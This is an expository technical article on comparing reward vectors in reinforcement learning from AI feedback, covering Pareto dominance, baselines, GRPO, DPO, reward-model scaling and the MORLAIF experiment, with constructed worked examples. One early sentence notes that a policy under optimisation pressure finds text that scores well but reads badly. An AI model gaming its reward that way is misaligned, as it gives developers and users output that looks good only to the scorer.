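# Pareto dominance and baseline comparison for reward vectors in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

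## Reward vectors, baselines and Pareto dominance

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model to give more of the kinds of answer that another model scores highly. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the answers. Developers usually want several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so an answer may receive a list of scores, called a reward vector. Two reward vectors may have no clear order, because each can be higher on a different quality. Pareto dominance, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a cautious way of ordering them, in which one vector beats another only if it is at least as high on every score and higher on at least one. The vector is compared with a baseline, a term with several meanings in this field.

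### From sampled answers to an updated model

Training begins with a model that can already follow instructions, called the starting model. Researchers call the model under training a policy, because it gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, and training changes those probabilities. Bai and colleagues first tried RLAIF in 2022, with a mixture of human and AI judgements. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) then compared the two sources of judgement directly. The models in both studies are old now, but the training steps have changed little.

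Lee and colleagues gave an AI judge a prompt, two candidate answers and an instruction to pick the better one as "1" or "2". They used the probabilities the judge gave to those two tokens, say 0.6 and 0.4, as a label. Judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the answers, the smallest judge they tried still chose the same position in 56% of cases, and the largest did so in 18%. They therefore asked twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these labels. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number, and it was trained to score the answers the judge favoured higher. Finally, the policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an update made high-scoring answers more probable.

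A reward model is only a stand-in for quality, and a policy under enough pressure will find text that scores well and reads badly. The training objective therefore carries a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{start})\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. Human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time. The figure for a policy trained on human feedback was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

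The separate reward model is optional, because a prompted judge can supply the reward directly. A reward model learns from answers typical of the starting model and becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average rating, weighted by the judge's probabilities. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also trains the judge, a language model that reasons before it scores, and uses its score in nearly the same objective, including the drift penalty. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training is now one part of a longer process, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Many current systems take some of their scores from such programs.

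### From one judge to several

Some qualities conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A full answer to a question about a dangerous procedure helps the person who asked but may harm someone else. Refusing avoids that risk but leaves the person without help. Lee and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks. On the harmlessness task, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, up from 64% for the starting model. The main results give only one measure per task, so they don't show whether the gain in harmlessness reduced helpfulness.

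Engineers can combine such qualities into one reward by choosing weights in advance. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that this makes engineers guess at the effects of a trade-off that should be decided by the people who live with the result. A single reward also makes behaviour harder to explain afterwards, because a fall in the total does not show which quality fell. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to conflicting values and stakeholders. The language-model work they survey includes one project with separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and another with 19 objectives.

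Rubrics have since increased the number of scores further. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, often written for one particular prompt. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge marks each criterion true or false, and each satisfied criterion earns a preset weight.

*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses graded scores. Its judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1, rates each answer from 0 to 5 on correctness, relevance, level of detail, fluency, logical flow, adherence to instructions, structure and tone. Each quality has its own judging prompt that describes every grade. For level of detail, a 5 requires complete and specific coverage, and a 0 marks a very brief or off-topic answer. With eight answers to each prompt, the judge must produce 64 scores before the policy learns from that prompt, and Zhi and colleagues acknowledge the time and computation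 this requires.

The SPARD experiments also provide some evidence that scoring criteria separately is worthwhile. One comparison policy learned from a single overall score, which the judge gave after reading all the criteria together, and another learned from the plain average of separate scores. Over seven benchmarks, the policy trained on separate scores averaged 48.46 against 45.59 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 62.17 against 61.74 with Qwen3-8B, where the margin is slight. Both policies were still updated using only one number per answer. SPARD also uses one number, since it changes the weights during training but still adds the scores up.

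### Comparing two vectors

Suppose two judges score each answer from 0 to 5, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, where higher is better. An answer that gets 4 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness has the reward vector (4, 3).

A policy's value vector is its average reward vector over a set of prompts. If its answers to two prompts score (4, 3) and (2, 5), its value vector on those prompts is (3, 4). Hayes and colleagues define the value vector for agents that act over many steps, as an expected sum of rewards where later rewards may count for less. When a language model gives one answer and receives one set of scores, the sum has only one term.

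Scalarisation turns a vector into one number. A weighted sum with weights of one half turns (5, 1) into 3 and (3, 2) into 2.5, so (5, 1) ranks higher. Taking the minimum turns them into 1 and 2, so (3, 2) ranks higher. Each function yields a complete ranking, and the choice of function determines how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth.

Pareto dominance makes no such choice. For vectors $v$ and $v'$ with $d$ components,

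$$v \succ v' \iff v_i \ge v'_i \text{ for every } i \ \text{ and } \ v_j > v'_j \text{ for some } j .$$

The vector (4, 3) dominates (4, 2) because its helpfulness score is equal and its harmlessness score is higher. If (4, 2) is the baseline's vector, a change that produces (4, 3) is a Pareto improvement. A stricter form of dominance requires a higher score on every component. By that standard, (5, 3) dominates (4, 2), but (4, 3) does not because the helpfulness scores are tied.

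Two reward vectors are incomparable when each is higher than the other on at least one objective. If answers are scored on helpfulness and harmlessness, an answer at (5, 1) is more helpful but less harmless than one at (3, 4), and neither is better without some view on how to trade off the two qualities. Policies can be incomparable in the same way. In *ParetoSlider*, a system for image and video models, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) apply this comparison to value vectors, which contain each policy's average reward on every objective.

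The Pareto front of a set contains the members that no other member dominates. In the set (5, 1), (3, 4), (3, 2) and (4, 1), the front consists of (5, 1) and (3, 4). If (5, 4) is added, it becomes the only member of the front. Hayes and colleagues define the front over all possible policies, whereas *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) defines it for any set of vectors. Only the wider definition is practical for language models, since nobody can list every possible model, so a "front" in an experiment is the front of the models that somebody trained. A vector on the front may not improve on the baseline. In the original set, (5, 1) is on the front but has a lower harmlessness score than (3, 2), if that is the baseline.

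Hayes and colleagues advise against treating the Pareto front as the answer to every multi-objective problem. It is often too large to compute, and known user preferences may rule out most of it. Dominance is most useful as a filter, and someone still has to choose among the options that remain.

The benchmark scores below, from Zhi and colleagues, show how the definitions apply to real models. They are not the rewards used in training. Programs check the instruction-following (IFEval) and coding (LiveCodeBench) answers, and AI judges grade the rest, including answers to GPQA's multiple-choice science questions.

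| Policy | IFEval | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, starting model | 70.79 | 33.84 | 39.75 | 10.70 | 48.09 | 77.93 | 41.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, equal weights | 73.75 | 35.35 | 40.00 | 14.40 | 50.89 | 79.75 | 45.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SPARD | 75.78 | 38.38 | 41.75 | 15.60 | 52.49 | 81.38 | 44.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 86.32 | 42.93 | 52.50 | 42.00 | 69.90 | 75.06 | 55.21 |
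| Qwen3-8B, equal weights | 86.32 | 46.97 | 52.75 | 44.30 | 72.16 | 76.81 | 55.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, SPARD | 88.17 | 49.49 | 54.75 | 45.90 | 73.95 | 78.31 | 55.29 |

On Qwen3-8B, the equal-weights policy dominates the starting model but does not meet the stricter form because the two tie on IFEval. SPARD beats the starting model on all seven benchmarks with both models. Against equal weights, SPARD leads on six benchmarks and trails on WildBench, so the two are incomparable even though SPARD has the higher average. The WildBench gap on Qwen2.5-7B is 0.23 points, and the results include no margin of error. SPARD's lead over the Qwen3-8B starting model on the same benchmark is only 0.08 points. Dominance treats a lead of 0.08 points the same as a lead of six, so noise in the measured averages can change the verdict.

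### What can serve as the baseline

A claim of Pareto improvement means little until the baseline has a name. Five candidates recur:

- The starting model, which shows whether training helped at all. The 71% that Lee and colleagues report is a win rate over this baseline.
- A model trained on a single reward, which shows whether several rewards did better than one. Zhi and colleagues include two such models, one with a conventional reward model and one with the judge's overall score.
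- The model's own draft. The model answers, revises its answer, and the judges score both versions.
- Another sampled answer to the same prompt, as when a judge compares two candidates.
- The group average, meaning the mean score of several answers sampled for one prompt.

Comparing one model with another uses value vectors, which are averaged over many prompts, while comparing an answer with a draft, a rival answer or a group average uses rewards for a single prompt. The two kinds of comparison can give different results. Suppose a starting model scores (3, 3) on each of two prompts, and a trained model scores (5, 2) on one and (2, 5) on the other. The trained model's value vector is (3.5, 3.5), which dominates (3, 3), yet neither of its answers is a Pareto improvement on the answer it replaced.

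### The baseline inside a training update

In the mathematics of policy updates "baseline" has a second meaning: a number subtracted from the reward to make learning steadier. A policy-gradient method estimates the direction in which to change the model from sampled answers:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

If every reward is positive and $b$ is zero, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled answer, even a bad one, so the result depends heavily on which answers were sampled. If $b$ is near the average reward, answers that score above $b$ gain probability and those below it lose some, and the gradient estimate varies less from sample to sample. The estimate's average stays the same as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one and a constant push on all of them cancels out. The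 difference $r-b$ is called the advantage. Lee and colleagues obtained $b$ from a value model, a second network trained to predict the reward.

A positive advantage does not show improvement over the starting model, because the subtracted baseline tracks the current policy. If that policy has deteriorated, a mediocre answer can score above its average and be made more likely. The drift penalty does refer to the starting model, but it measures distance in probabilities, so it penalizes a change that improves every reward as much as an equally large change that hurts. We have to score both the trained policy and the starting model on every reward to find out whether the trained policy dominates.

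*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. That network is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each prompt, the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer receives a single reward $r_i$. Its advantage is $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (The mean includes the answer's own reward, which, ignoring the division, only scales the expected update by $(G-1)/G$.) The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It limits how much a large change in any answer's probability can improve the objective, and it usually includes the drift penalty. When all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only the penalty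 to the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes for problems that all or none of the samples solve. AI judges also produce partial ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight answers, six of which score 0.8, so that 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

With several judges, ordinary GRPO first has to combine each answer's scores into one number, a step called scalarisation. Suppose four answers score (5, 1), (3, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 1), where the second score is for harmlessness. Equal weights give 3, 3, 2.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.61, so the advantages are roughly 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. The first two answers get the same advantage, even though (3, 3) dominates the group's average vector, (3, 2), while (5, 1) is incomparable with it because it scores higher on the first measure but lower on harmlessness.

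Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works from pairs and needs no separate reward model. Each training example holds a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$; the verdict may come from a person or an AI judge. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{start}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{start}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

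where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the starting model, faster than the rejected one does, and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to that model. The rejected answer is the baseline that the preferred one has to beat. When one answer's reward vector dominates the other's, the label follows at once. When the two are incomparable, the developer must either scalarise them or leave the pair out.

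## A worked comparison of four policies with a baseline

Suppose a developer trains four policies, A, B, C and D, from one starting model and scores all five on the same prompts. Three AI judges rate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 0 to 1, and the starting model is the baseline. The case is constructed, and its averages count as exact. (Real averages carry sampling error, which Multi-Objective SPIBB handles by asking for no loss on any reward with high probability.)

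| Policy | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.600 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.683 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.567 |

### The ten pairs

Five policies make ten pairs. To compare a pair, subtract one value vector from the other and look at the signs.

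| Difference | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − baseline | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 | A dominates |
| C − baseline | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 | C dominates |
| D − baseline | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | Baseline dominates |
| A − D | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.05 | A dominates |
| C − D | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.15 | C dominates |
| B − baseline | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.05 | Incomparable |
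| A − B | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.05 | Incomparable |
| A − C | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | Incomparable |
| B − C | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 | Incomparable |
| B − D | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.10 | Incomparable |

A and C are Pareto improvements on the baseline, and D is worse than the baseline. B has the largest gain in helpfulness but the lowest honesty score, so it is incomparable with every other policy in the table, including D, which has the worst average.

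The plain average hides this. It puts B at 0.667 and the baseline at 0.600, so a developer who looked only at that number would see a clear gain and no sign that honesty fell. The verdict depends on the weights. Let honesty have weight $w$ and let the other two qualities share the rest equally. B's lead over the baseline is then

$$0.20\cdot\tfrac{1-w}{2}+0.05\cdot\tfrac{1-w}{2}-0.05\,w=0.125-0.175\,w ,$$

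which reaches zero at $w=5/7$, or about 0.71. Above that weight the baseline comes out ahead.

### What kind of order this is

Pareto dominance is a strict partial order. It is irreflexive, meaning that no vector dominates itself, because no vector is higher than itself on any component. It is also transitive, meaning that if $x$ dominates $y$ and $y$ dominates $z$, then $x$ dominates $z$. This holds because $x_i\ge y_i\ge z_i$ on every component, and $x$ is strictly higher than $z$ on any component where it is strictly higher than $y$. Two vectors can't dominate each other, since transitivity would then make each dominate itself. The order is partial because neither of two different vectors has to dominate the other.

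The table is consistent with transitivity, since A dominates the baseline, the baseline dominates D, and A dominates D. The same holds with C in place of A. Transitivity is useful to a developer who replaces the baseline with each new release. If every release dominates the one before, the latest dominates the first, so the developer doesn't need to compare them directly. This is no longer guaranteed if any release is incomparable with the one before. For example, B is incomparable with the baseline and does not dominate D, even though the baseline does.

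Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train models on comparisons between answers. Their method accepts comparison rules other than Pareto dominance, but only if the rule gives a strict partial order.

### Incomparable policies are not tied

Incomparability, where neither policy dominates the other, differs from a tie because it is not transitive. If A tied with B and B tied with the baseline, A would tie with the baseline. Here, A is incomparable with B, and B with the baseline, yet A dominates the baseline. Similarly, C and D are both incomparable with B, and C dominates D.

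So no single number can represent the order. If a reward gave incomparable policies equal values, A would equal B and B would equal the baseline, which would erase A's improvement over the baseline. Yamashita and colleagues give a small example with programmed checks instead of AI judges. Three programs run against three tests, with results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), where 1 is a pass. The first program passes everything the third passes and one test more. The second passes only the test that both others fail, so it is incomparable with each of them. If incomparable programs received equal rewards, the first and third would also tie, and training would lose the one improvement that the tests had established.

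Only answers with identical vectors are really tied, because every scalarisation gives them the same number.

### Dominance as agreement among all weightings

The 5/7 threshold is an instance of the general fact that $x$ dominates $y$ exactly when $x$ has a higher weighted sum than $y$ for every choice of strictly positive weights.

One direction has a short proof. Let $d=x-y$. If $x$ dominates $y$, no $d_i$ is negative and at least one is positive, so $\sum_i w_i d_i$ is positive whenever every weight $w_i$ is positive.

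Conversely, suppose every strictly positive weighting prefers $x$. If some component $d_k$ were negative, we could give it weight $1-(m-1)\varepsilon$ and give each of the other $m-1$ components a small weight $\varepsilon > 0$. The weighted sum approaches $d_k$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ the sum would be negative and the weighting would prefer $y$, which contradicts the assumption. So no component of $d$ is negative. The components cannot all be zero either, because the weighted sum would then be zero. Hence $x$ is at least as high as $y$ on every component and higher on at least one.

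The weights have to be strictly positive. If all the weight goes to harmlessness, A and the baseline tie at 0.70, although A dominates.

It follows that when two policies are incomparable, each has the higher weighted sum under some positive weightings. The baseline scores higher than B only when honesty's weight exceeds harmlessness's weight plus four times helpfulness's weight. All possible weightings can be drawn as a triangle, with each corner putting all the weight on one quality. The weightings that favour the baseline form a smaller triangle at the honesty corner, covering a fifth of one adjoining edge and half of the other, and therefore a tenth of the area. B scores higher under the other nine-tenths of weightings, but neither policy dominates the other. A developer who knows that honesty will get less than half the weight can safely rank B higher, but that ranking relies on information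 about the weights that the dominance order doesn't use.

The equivalence applies to pairs of policies, but choosing the best of a whole set by a weighted sum can miss good candidates. A, B and C make up the Pareto front here. B scores highest under weights that favour helpfulness and C scores highest under equal weights, but no strictly positive weighting ranks A first. A mixed policy that uses B a random third of the time and C otherwise has the value vector (0.70, 0.55, 0.783), which dominates A. Every positive weighting therefore scores the mixture above A, and since the mixture's score is a weighted average of B's and C's, at least one of them must also score above A.

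Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe the same limit for language models. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is on the Pareto front, but training this way reaches only the policies on the front that maximise some weighted sum. The limit would disappear if policies could be mixed freely and the weights kept positive, but they call this an idealisation for any single trained model. So a developer who trains with weighted sums may never find a policy like A, even though A improves on the baseline without scoring lower on any reward.

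### Averages can hide losses on individual prompts

If a policy's answer dominates the baseline's on every prompt, its average dominates too. Depending on the mix of prompts, a policy can also dominate on average when none of its individual answers does. Suppose a new policy's answers differ from the baseline's by (+3, −1) on one kind of prompt and (−1, +3) on another. With equal numbers of each, the average difference is (+1, +1), which is a Pareto improvement even though the new policy dominates on neither kind. If a share $p$ of prompts is of the first kind, the average difference is $(4p-1,\;3-4p)$, so the new policy dominates when $p$ is between one quarter and three quarters. At 80%, the difference is (+2.2, −0.2), and the two policies are incomparable. A Pareto improvement measured on a benchmark may therefore not hold for users who send a different mix of prompts.

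Conversely, a policy can dominate the baseline on most prompts but not on average. Suppose it gains (+1, +1) on nine prompts out of ten and changes by (0, −10) on the tenth. It then dominates on 90% of prompts, but its average difference from the baseline is (+0.9, −0.1). The per-prompt comparison matters to a user with one question, who is affected by only one answer. A developer choosing between releases has to look at averages, ideally alongside the per-prompt results.

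### Rescaling a score

A change of scale also affects the two levels differently. Squaring every honesty score keeps the answers in the same order on honesty, because squaring is increasing between 0 and 1. Dominance between two answers depends only on their order on each component, so it cannot change.

Squaring the scores can change which policy has the higher average, even though it preserves each judge's ranking of any two answers. B's honesty average of 0.45 might come from two equally common kinds of prompt, with scores of 0.1 on one kind and 0.8 on the other, while the baseline scores 0.5 on both. After squaring, the baseline averages 0.25 and B averages $(0.01+0.64)/2=0.325$. B is now ahead on honesty as well as on the other two qualities, so it dominates the baseline.

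Only rescalings of the form $ar+b$, with $a$ positive, are sure to keep the order of averages. Any claim about policies therefore depends on the choice of scale, which is easy to overlook. A common method of training reward models, described below, makes differences in score correspond to log-odds of winning. Converting those scores to win probabilities before averaging can change which policy dominates, because the conversion is nonlinear. The problem is worse for a reward model trained only to order answers correctly, because the spacing of its scores has no fixed meaning. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes such an objective, called "order consistency", as an alternative to the usual one.

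One way around the difficulty is to use ranks, since an exact rank stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the reward. Lee, Cho and Park use a smoothed form of each reward's rank within its batch to choose the next weightings for training, but they still train the policy itself on the raw rewards.

### Subtracting a baseline answer's score

Reward models have a further freedom that makes raw scores hard to compare. Developers usually train them with the Bradley–Terry loss, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) writes for a preferred answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$ as

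$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big).$$

Both answers in a training pair belong to the same prompt $x$, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. As Lambert notes, adding one constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward model that returns $r(x,y)+c(x)$ fits the data exactly as well as one that returns $r(x,y)$, for any function $c$.

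Suppose an honesty reward model gives the baseline's answer 0.2 and the new policy's answer 0.5 on one prompt, and 2.4 and 2.1 on another. The raw scores suggest that both policies are far more honest on the second prompt, but nothing in the training supports that reading. Adding 2 to both scores on the first prompt would have fitted the data equally well. Subtracting the baseline answer's score on the same prompt removes the arbitrary part:

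$$\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,b)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y)-r(x,b).$$

Here $b$ is the baseline's answer. The differences are +0.3 and −0.3 for any value of $c$. With several reward models, the same subtraction cancels the constants in each component, even though each model has its own.

The constants also cancel when someone compares two policies' averages over the same prompts, with equal numbers of answers to each prompt. They do not cancel when the policies answered different prompts, so a policy can appear to dominate because its prompts had higher constants. They also do not cancel if someone applies a nonlinear rescaling before subtracting. Training data that includes comparisons between answers to different prompts can reduce the problem, because these comparisons would constrain the prompts' constants relative to each other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*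 argues that annotators should also make such comparisons because the answers differ more and the pairs are easier to label correctly.

### Win rates against a common baseline

Many evaluations avoid scores and report how often a judge prefers a policy's answer to the baseline's. A win rate of this sort answers a question about the policy and the baseline. It does not settle which of two candidates is better, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Take two more constructed policies, P and Q, with these scores for one quality on three prompts:

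| Prompt | P | Baseline | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

P beats the baseline on two of the three prompts and Q beats it on only one, so a ranking by win rate against the baseline puts P first. But when P and Q are compared directly, Q wins on two of the three prompts. The three policies form a cycle in which P beats the baseline, the baseline beats Q, and Q beats P, even though all three have the same average score of 2. If win rates followed the Bradley–Terry formula, P's odds of 2 to 1 against the baseline and Q's odds of 1 to 2 would imply odds of 4 to 1 for P over Q, so P would win 80% of the time instead of a third. Dominance between value vectors is transitive, so it can't form a cycle.

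Real judges add further inconsistencies. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of instructions on which a judge's pairwise verdicts on three models contradicted one another. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the share was 4% to 8%, and it was highest when the three models were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23%. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models contained no cycles as long as it judged each pair in both orders, but the ranking by win rate still changed when the baseline changed.

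The effect persists with newer judges. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five of them compare 22 models in every possible pairing on 750 prompts, then checked how well each model would have served as the common baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairings. Using o3, the strongest of the 22, lowered the correlation to 0.818, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, and those prompts couldn't help rank the models that lost. The researchers estimate that confirming a 55% win rate between two models through o3 would take about 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. Models of middling strength made the best baselines, and the paper advises against using a common baseline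 to compare three or fewer models.

With several judges, each component has its own win rate against the baseline. A policy that wins more than half the time on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness has beaten the baseline according to those judges, but comparing it with another candidate requires running the two against each other. Similarly, A and C both dominate the baseline, but that doesn't determine which of the two to choose.

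### How the order thins out as scores multiply

Three judges left half of the pairs in the constructed case undecided. More judges usually leave more. Suppose a new policy is no better and no worse than the baseline overall, so that its difference on each of $m$ scores is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose also that the differences are independent and never exactly zero. It dominates the baseline only if all $m$ differences are positive, which happens with probability

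$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times\cdots\times\tfrac12}_{m}=2^{-m}.$$

The baseline also dominates the policy with probability $2^{-m}$, so the two are comparable with probability $2\cdot2^{-m}=2^{-(m-1)}$. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) give this formula for any two solutions to an optimisation problem in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* With three scores, a policy dominates the baseline by chance one time in 8 and is comparable to it one time in 4. With twelve scores, it dominates one time in 4,096 and is comparable one time in 2,048.

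Using more scores makes dominance harder to achieve by luck, but it also makes a real improvement harder to recognise. If a policy dominates its baseline on twelve independent scores, luck is a poor explanation. On three scores, luck is a fairly good explanation, because a developer who tries ten versions that are no better than the baseline should expect 1.25 of them to dominate. A policy with an independent 90% chance of beating the baseline on each score will beat it on all of three scores 73% of the time, but on all of twelve only 28% of the time.

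Comparable pairs become rare just as quickly among sampled answers. SPARD uses eight qualities and eight answers per prompt, which gives 28 pairs of answers to compare. If the qualities were independent and free of ties, only one pair in 128 would be comparable, or about 0.2 pairs per prompt. As comparable pairs become rarer, more solutions end up on the Pareto front. Allmendinger and colleagues generated artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5% of solutions were on the front with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. A front that holds nearly every solution is useless as a filter, and researchers who compare whole training methods often use hypervolume, the volume of score space that a method's policies dominate above some reference point. Vamplew and colleagues note that most multi-objective methods are efficient only for a few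 objectives, and that most work uses two to four, while a model aligned to Schwartz's list of basic human values would need ten.

Independence is a strong assumption, and correlation changes the figures a great deal. Suppose each difference is the sum of a separate part $e_i$ and a shared part $s$, such as a general impression of quality that affects every judge's score. If all these parts are independent and have the same symmetric distribution, any two differences have a correlation of one half. The policy dominates when $s + e_i$ is positive for every $i$, which means that $-s$ is smaller than every $e_i$. By symmetry, $-s$ has the same distribution as the $e_i$, so the probability that it is the smallest of the $m+1$ draws is $1/(m+1)$.

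| Number of scores | Dominates by luck, independent | Comparable, independent | Dominates by luck, correlation ½ | Comparable, correlation ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1/128 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 12 | 1/4,096 | 1/2,048 | 1/13 | 2/13 |

With twelve scores, the judges' shared bias raises the chance of dominating by luck from one in 4,096 to one in 13. Dominance across twelve such judges is therefore much weaker evidence than dominance across twelve independent ones. If all the scores moved together perfectly, the chance would be one half, the same as with a single judge.

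Negative correlation makes dominance less likely. In the extreme case, the differences between two policies' scores always add up to zero, so a gain on one score means a loss on another and neither policy can dominate. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores tend to be negatively correlated. Lee, Cho and Park scored answers from a model trained for neither quality and counted how often a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model ranked two answers in the same order. With two scores and no ties, this is how often one answer dominates the other. The share was 26% on two sets of dialogue prompts, compared with 50% for independent scores. For humour and helpfulness it was 36% and 38%, and for the quality and faithfulness of summaries it was 44%. These shares are for single answers. Differences between policies' averages may be more strongly or more weakly correlated, so they have to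 be measured separately.

Ties also affect how often one answer dominates another. Programmed checks only pass or fail an answer, so two answers often tie on a check. If each of two answers independently passes each check with probability one half, one dominates the other with probability $2\left[(3/4)^m-(1/2)^m\right]$ for $m$ checks. That is 59% for three checks and 6.3% for twelve, and the probability for twelve is about 130 times what it would be without ties. An AI judge's grades from 0 to 5 should fall between these checks and the finely graded scores of a reward model.

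Yamashita and colleagues measured how often answers dominate one another in practice, again using programmed checks. Before training, they sampled 8 or 16 answers per prompt on three instruction-following datasets, where each prompt had at most eight instructions to check. In 24% to 52% of the groups, all the answers had identical results. In 9% to 31%, some answers dominated others while some pairs were incomparable. In 1.3% or less, the results differed but no answer dominated another. A group of 16 has 120 pairs, so there is a good chance that at least one pair is ordered even when most are not.

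## MORLAIF: separate AI preference models against a single-model baseline

RLAIF usually trains one reward model to judge all aspects of an answer's quality. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) tested whether several narrower reward models would do better, and called the method MORLAIF. The experiment's language models are long outdated, but its design is still common. Each answer receives a reward vector, a formula turns the vector into one number for training, and an overall win rate measures the result.

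### One preference model per principle

Williams had a model that could already hold a conversation write two answers to each prompt from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo then compared each pair on one principle at a time, with instructions to judge that principle "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". Williams used the comparisons for each principle to train a separate preference model, which is a reward model learned from comparisons.

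Williams mentions twelve principles but lists thirteen: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. Some of these conflict. For example, a longer answer may score better on detail but worse on conciseness.

During reinforcement learning, all the preference models scored each answer, and a scalarisation function combined the scores into one reward. Williams trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which subtracts a value model's prediction from the reward and limits the size of each update. He trained five policies this way: GPT-2 in three sizes, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

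Williams also tested the preference models themselves by checking how often their combined scores agreed with the human choices in HH-RLHF's test set. All the combinations tested agreed more often than a single preference model did. A set of GPT-2-medium preference models was slightly more accurate than a single one built on Llama 2 7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2-medium. Narrow questions seem to be easier to learn, since accuracy on individual principles was generally much higher than accuracy on the human labels.

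### The two baselines and the win rates

The main baseline was a policy trained with one preference model. Following Bai and colleagues, Williams drew a principle from a written list for each comparison and trained the preference model on the resulting mix of judgments.

The other baseline used twelve preference models, but each learned the same mixed task. Combining several models can average out their individual errors, so a gain over one preference model might come from using twelve models rather than from separating the principles. Williams added this baseline to distinguish between the two explanations but does not discuss how it performed. The win rates in the paper compare MORLAIF with the single preference model, so both explanations remain possible.

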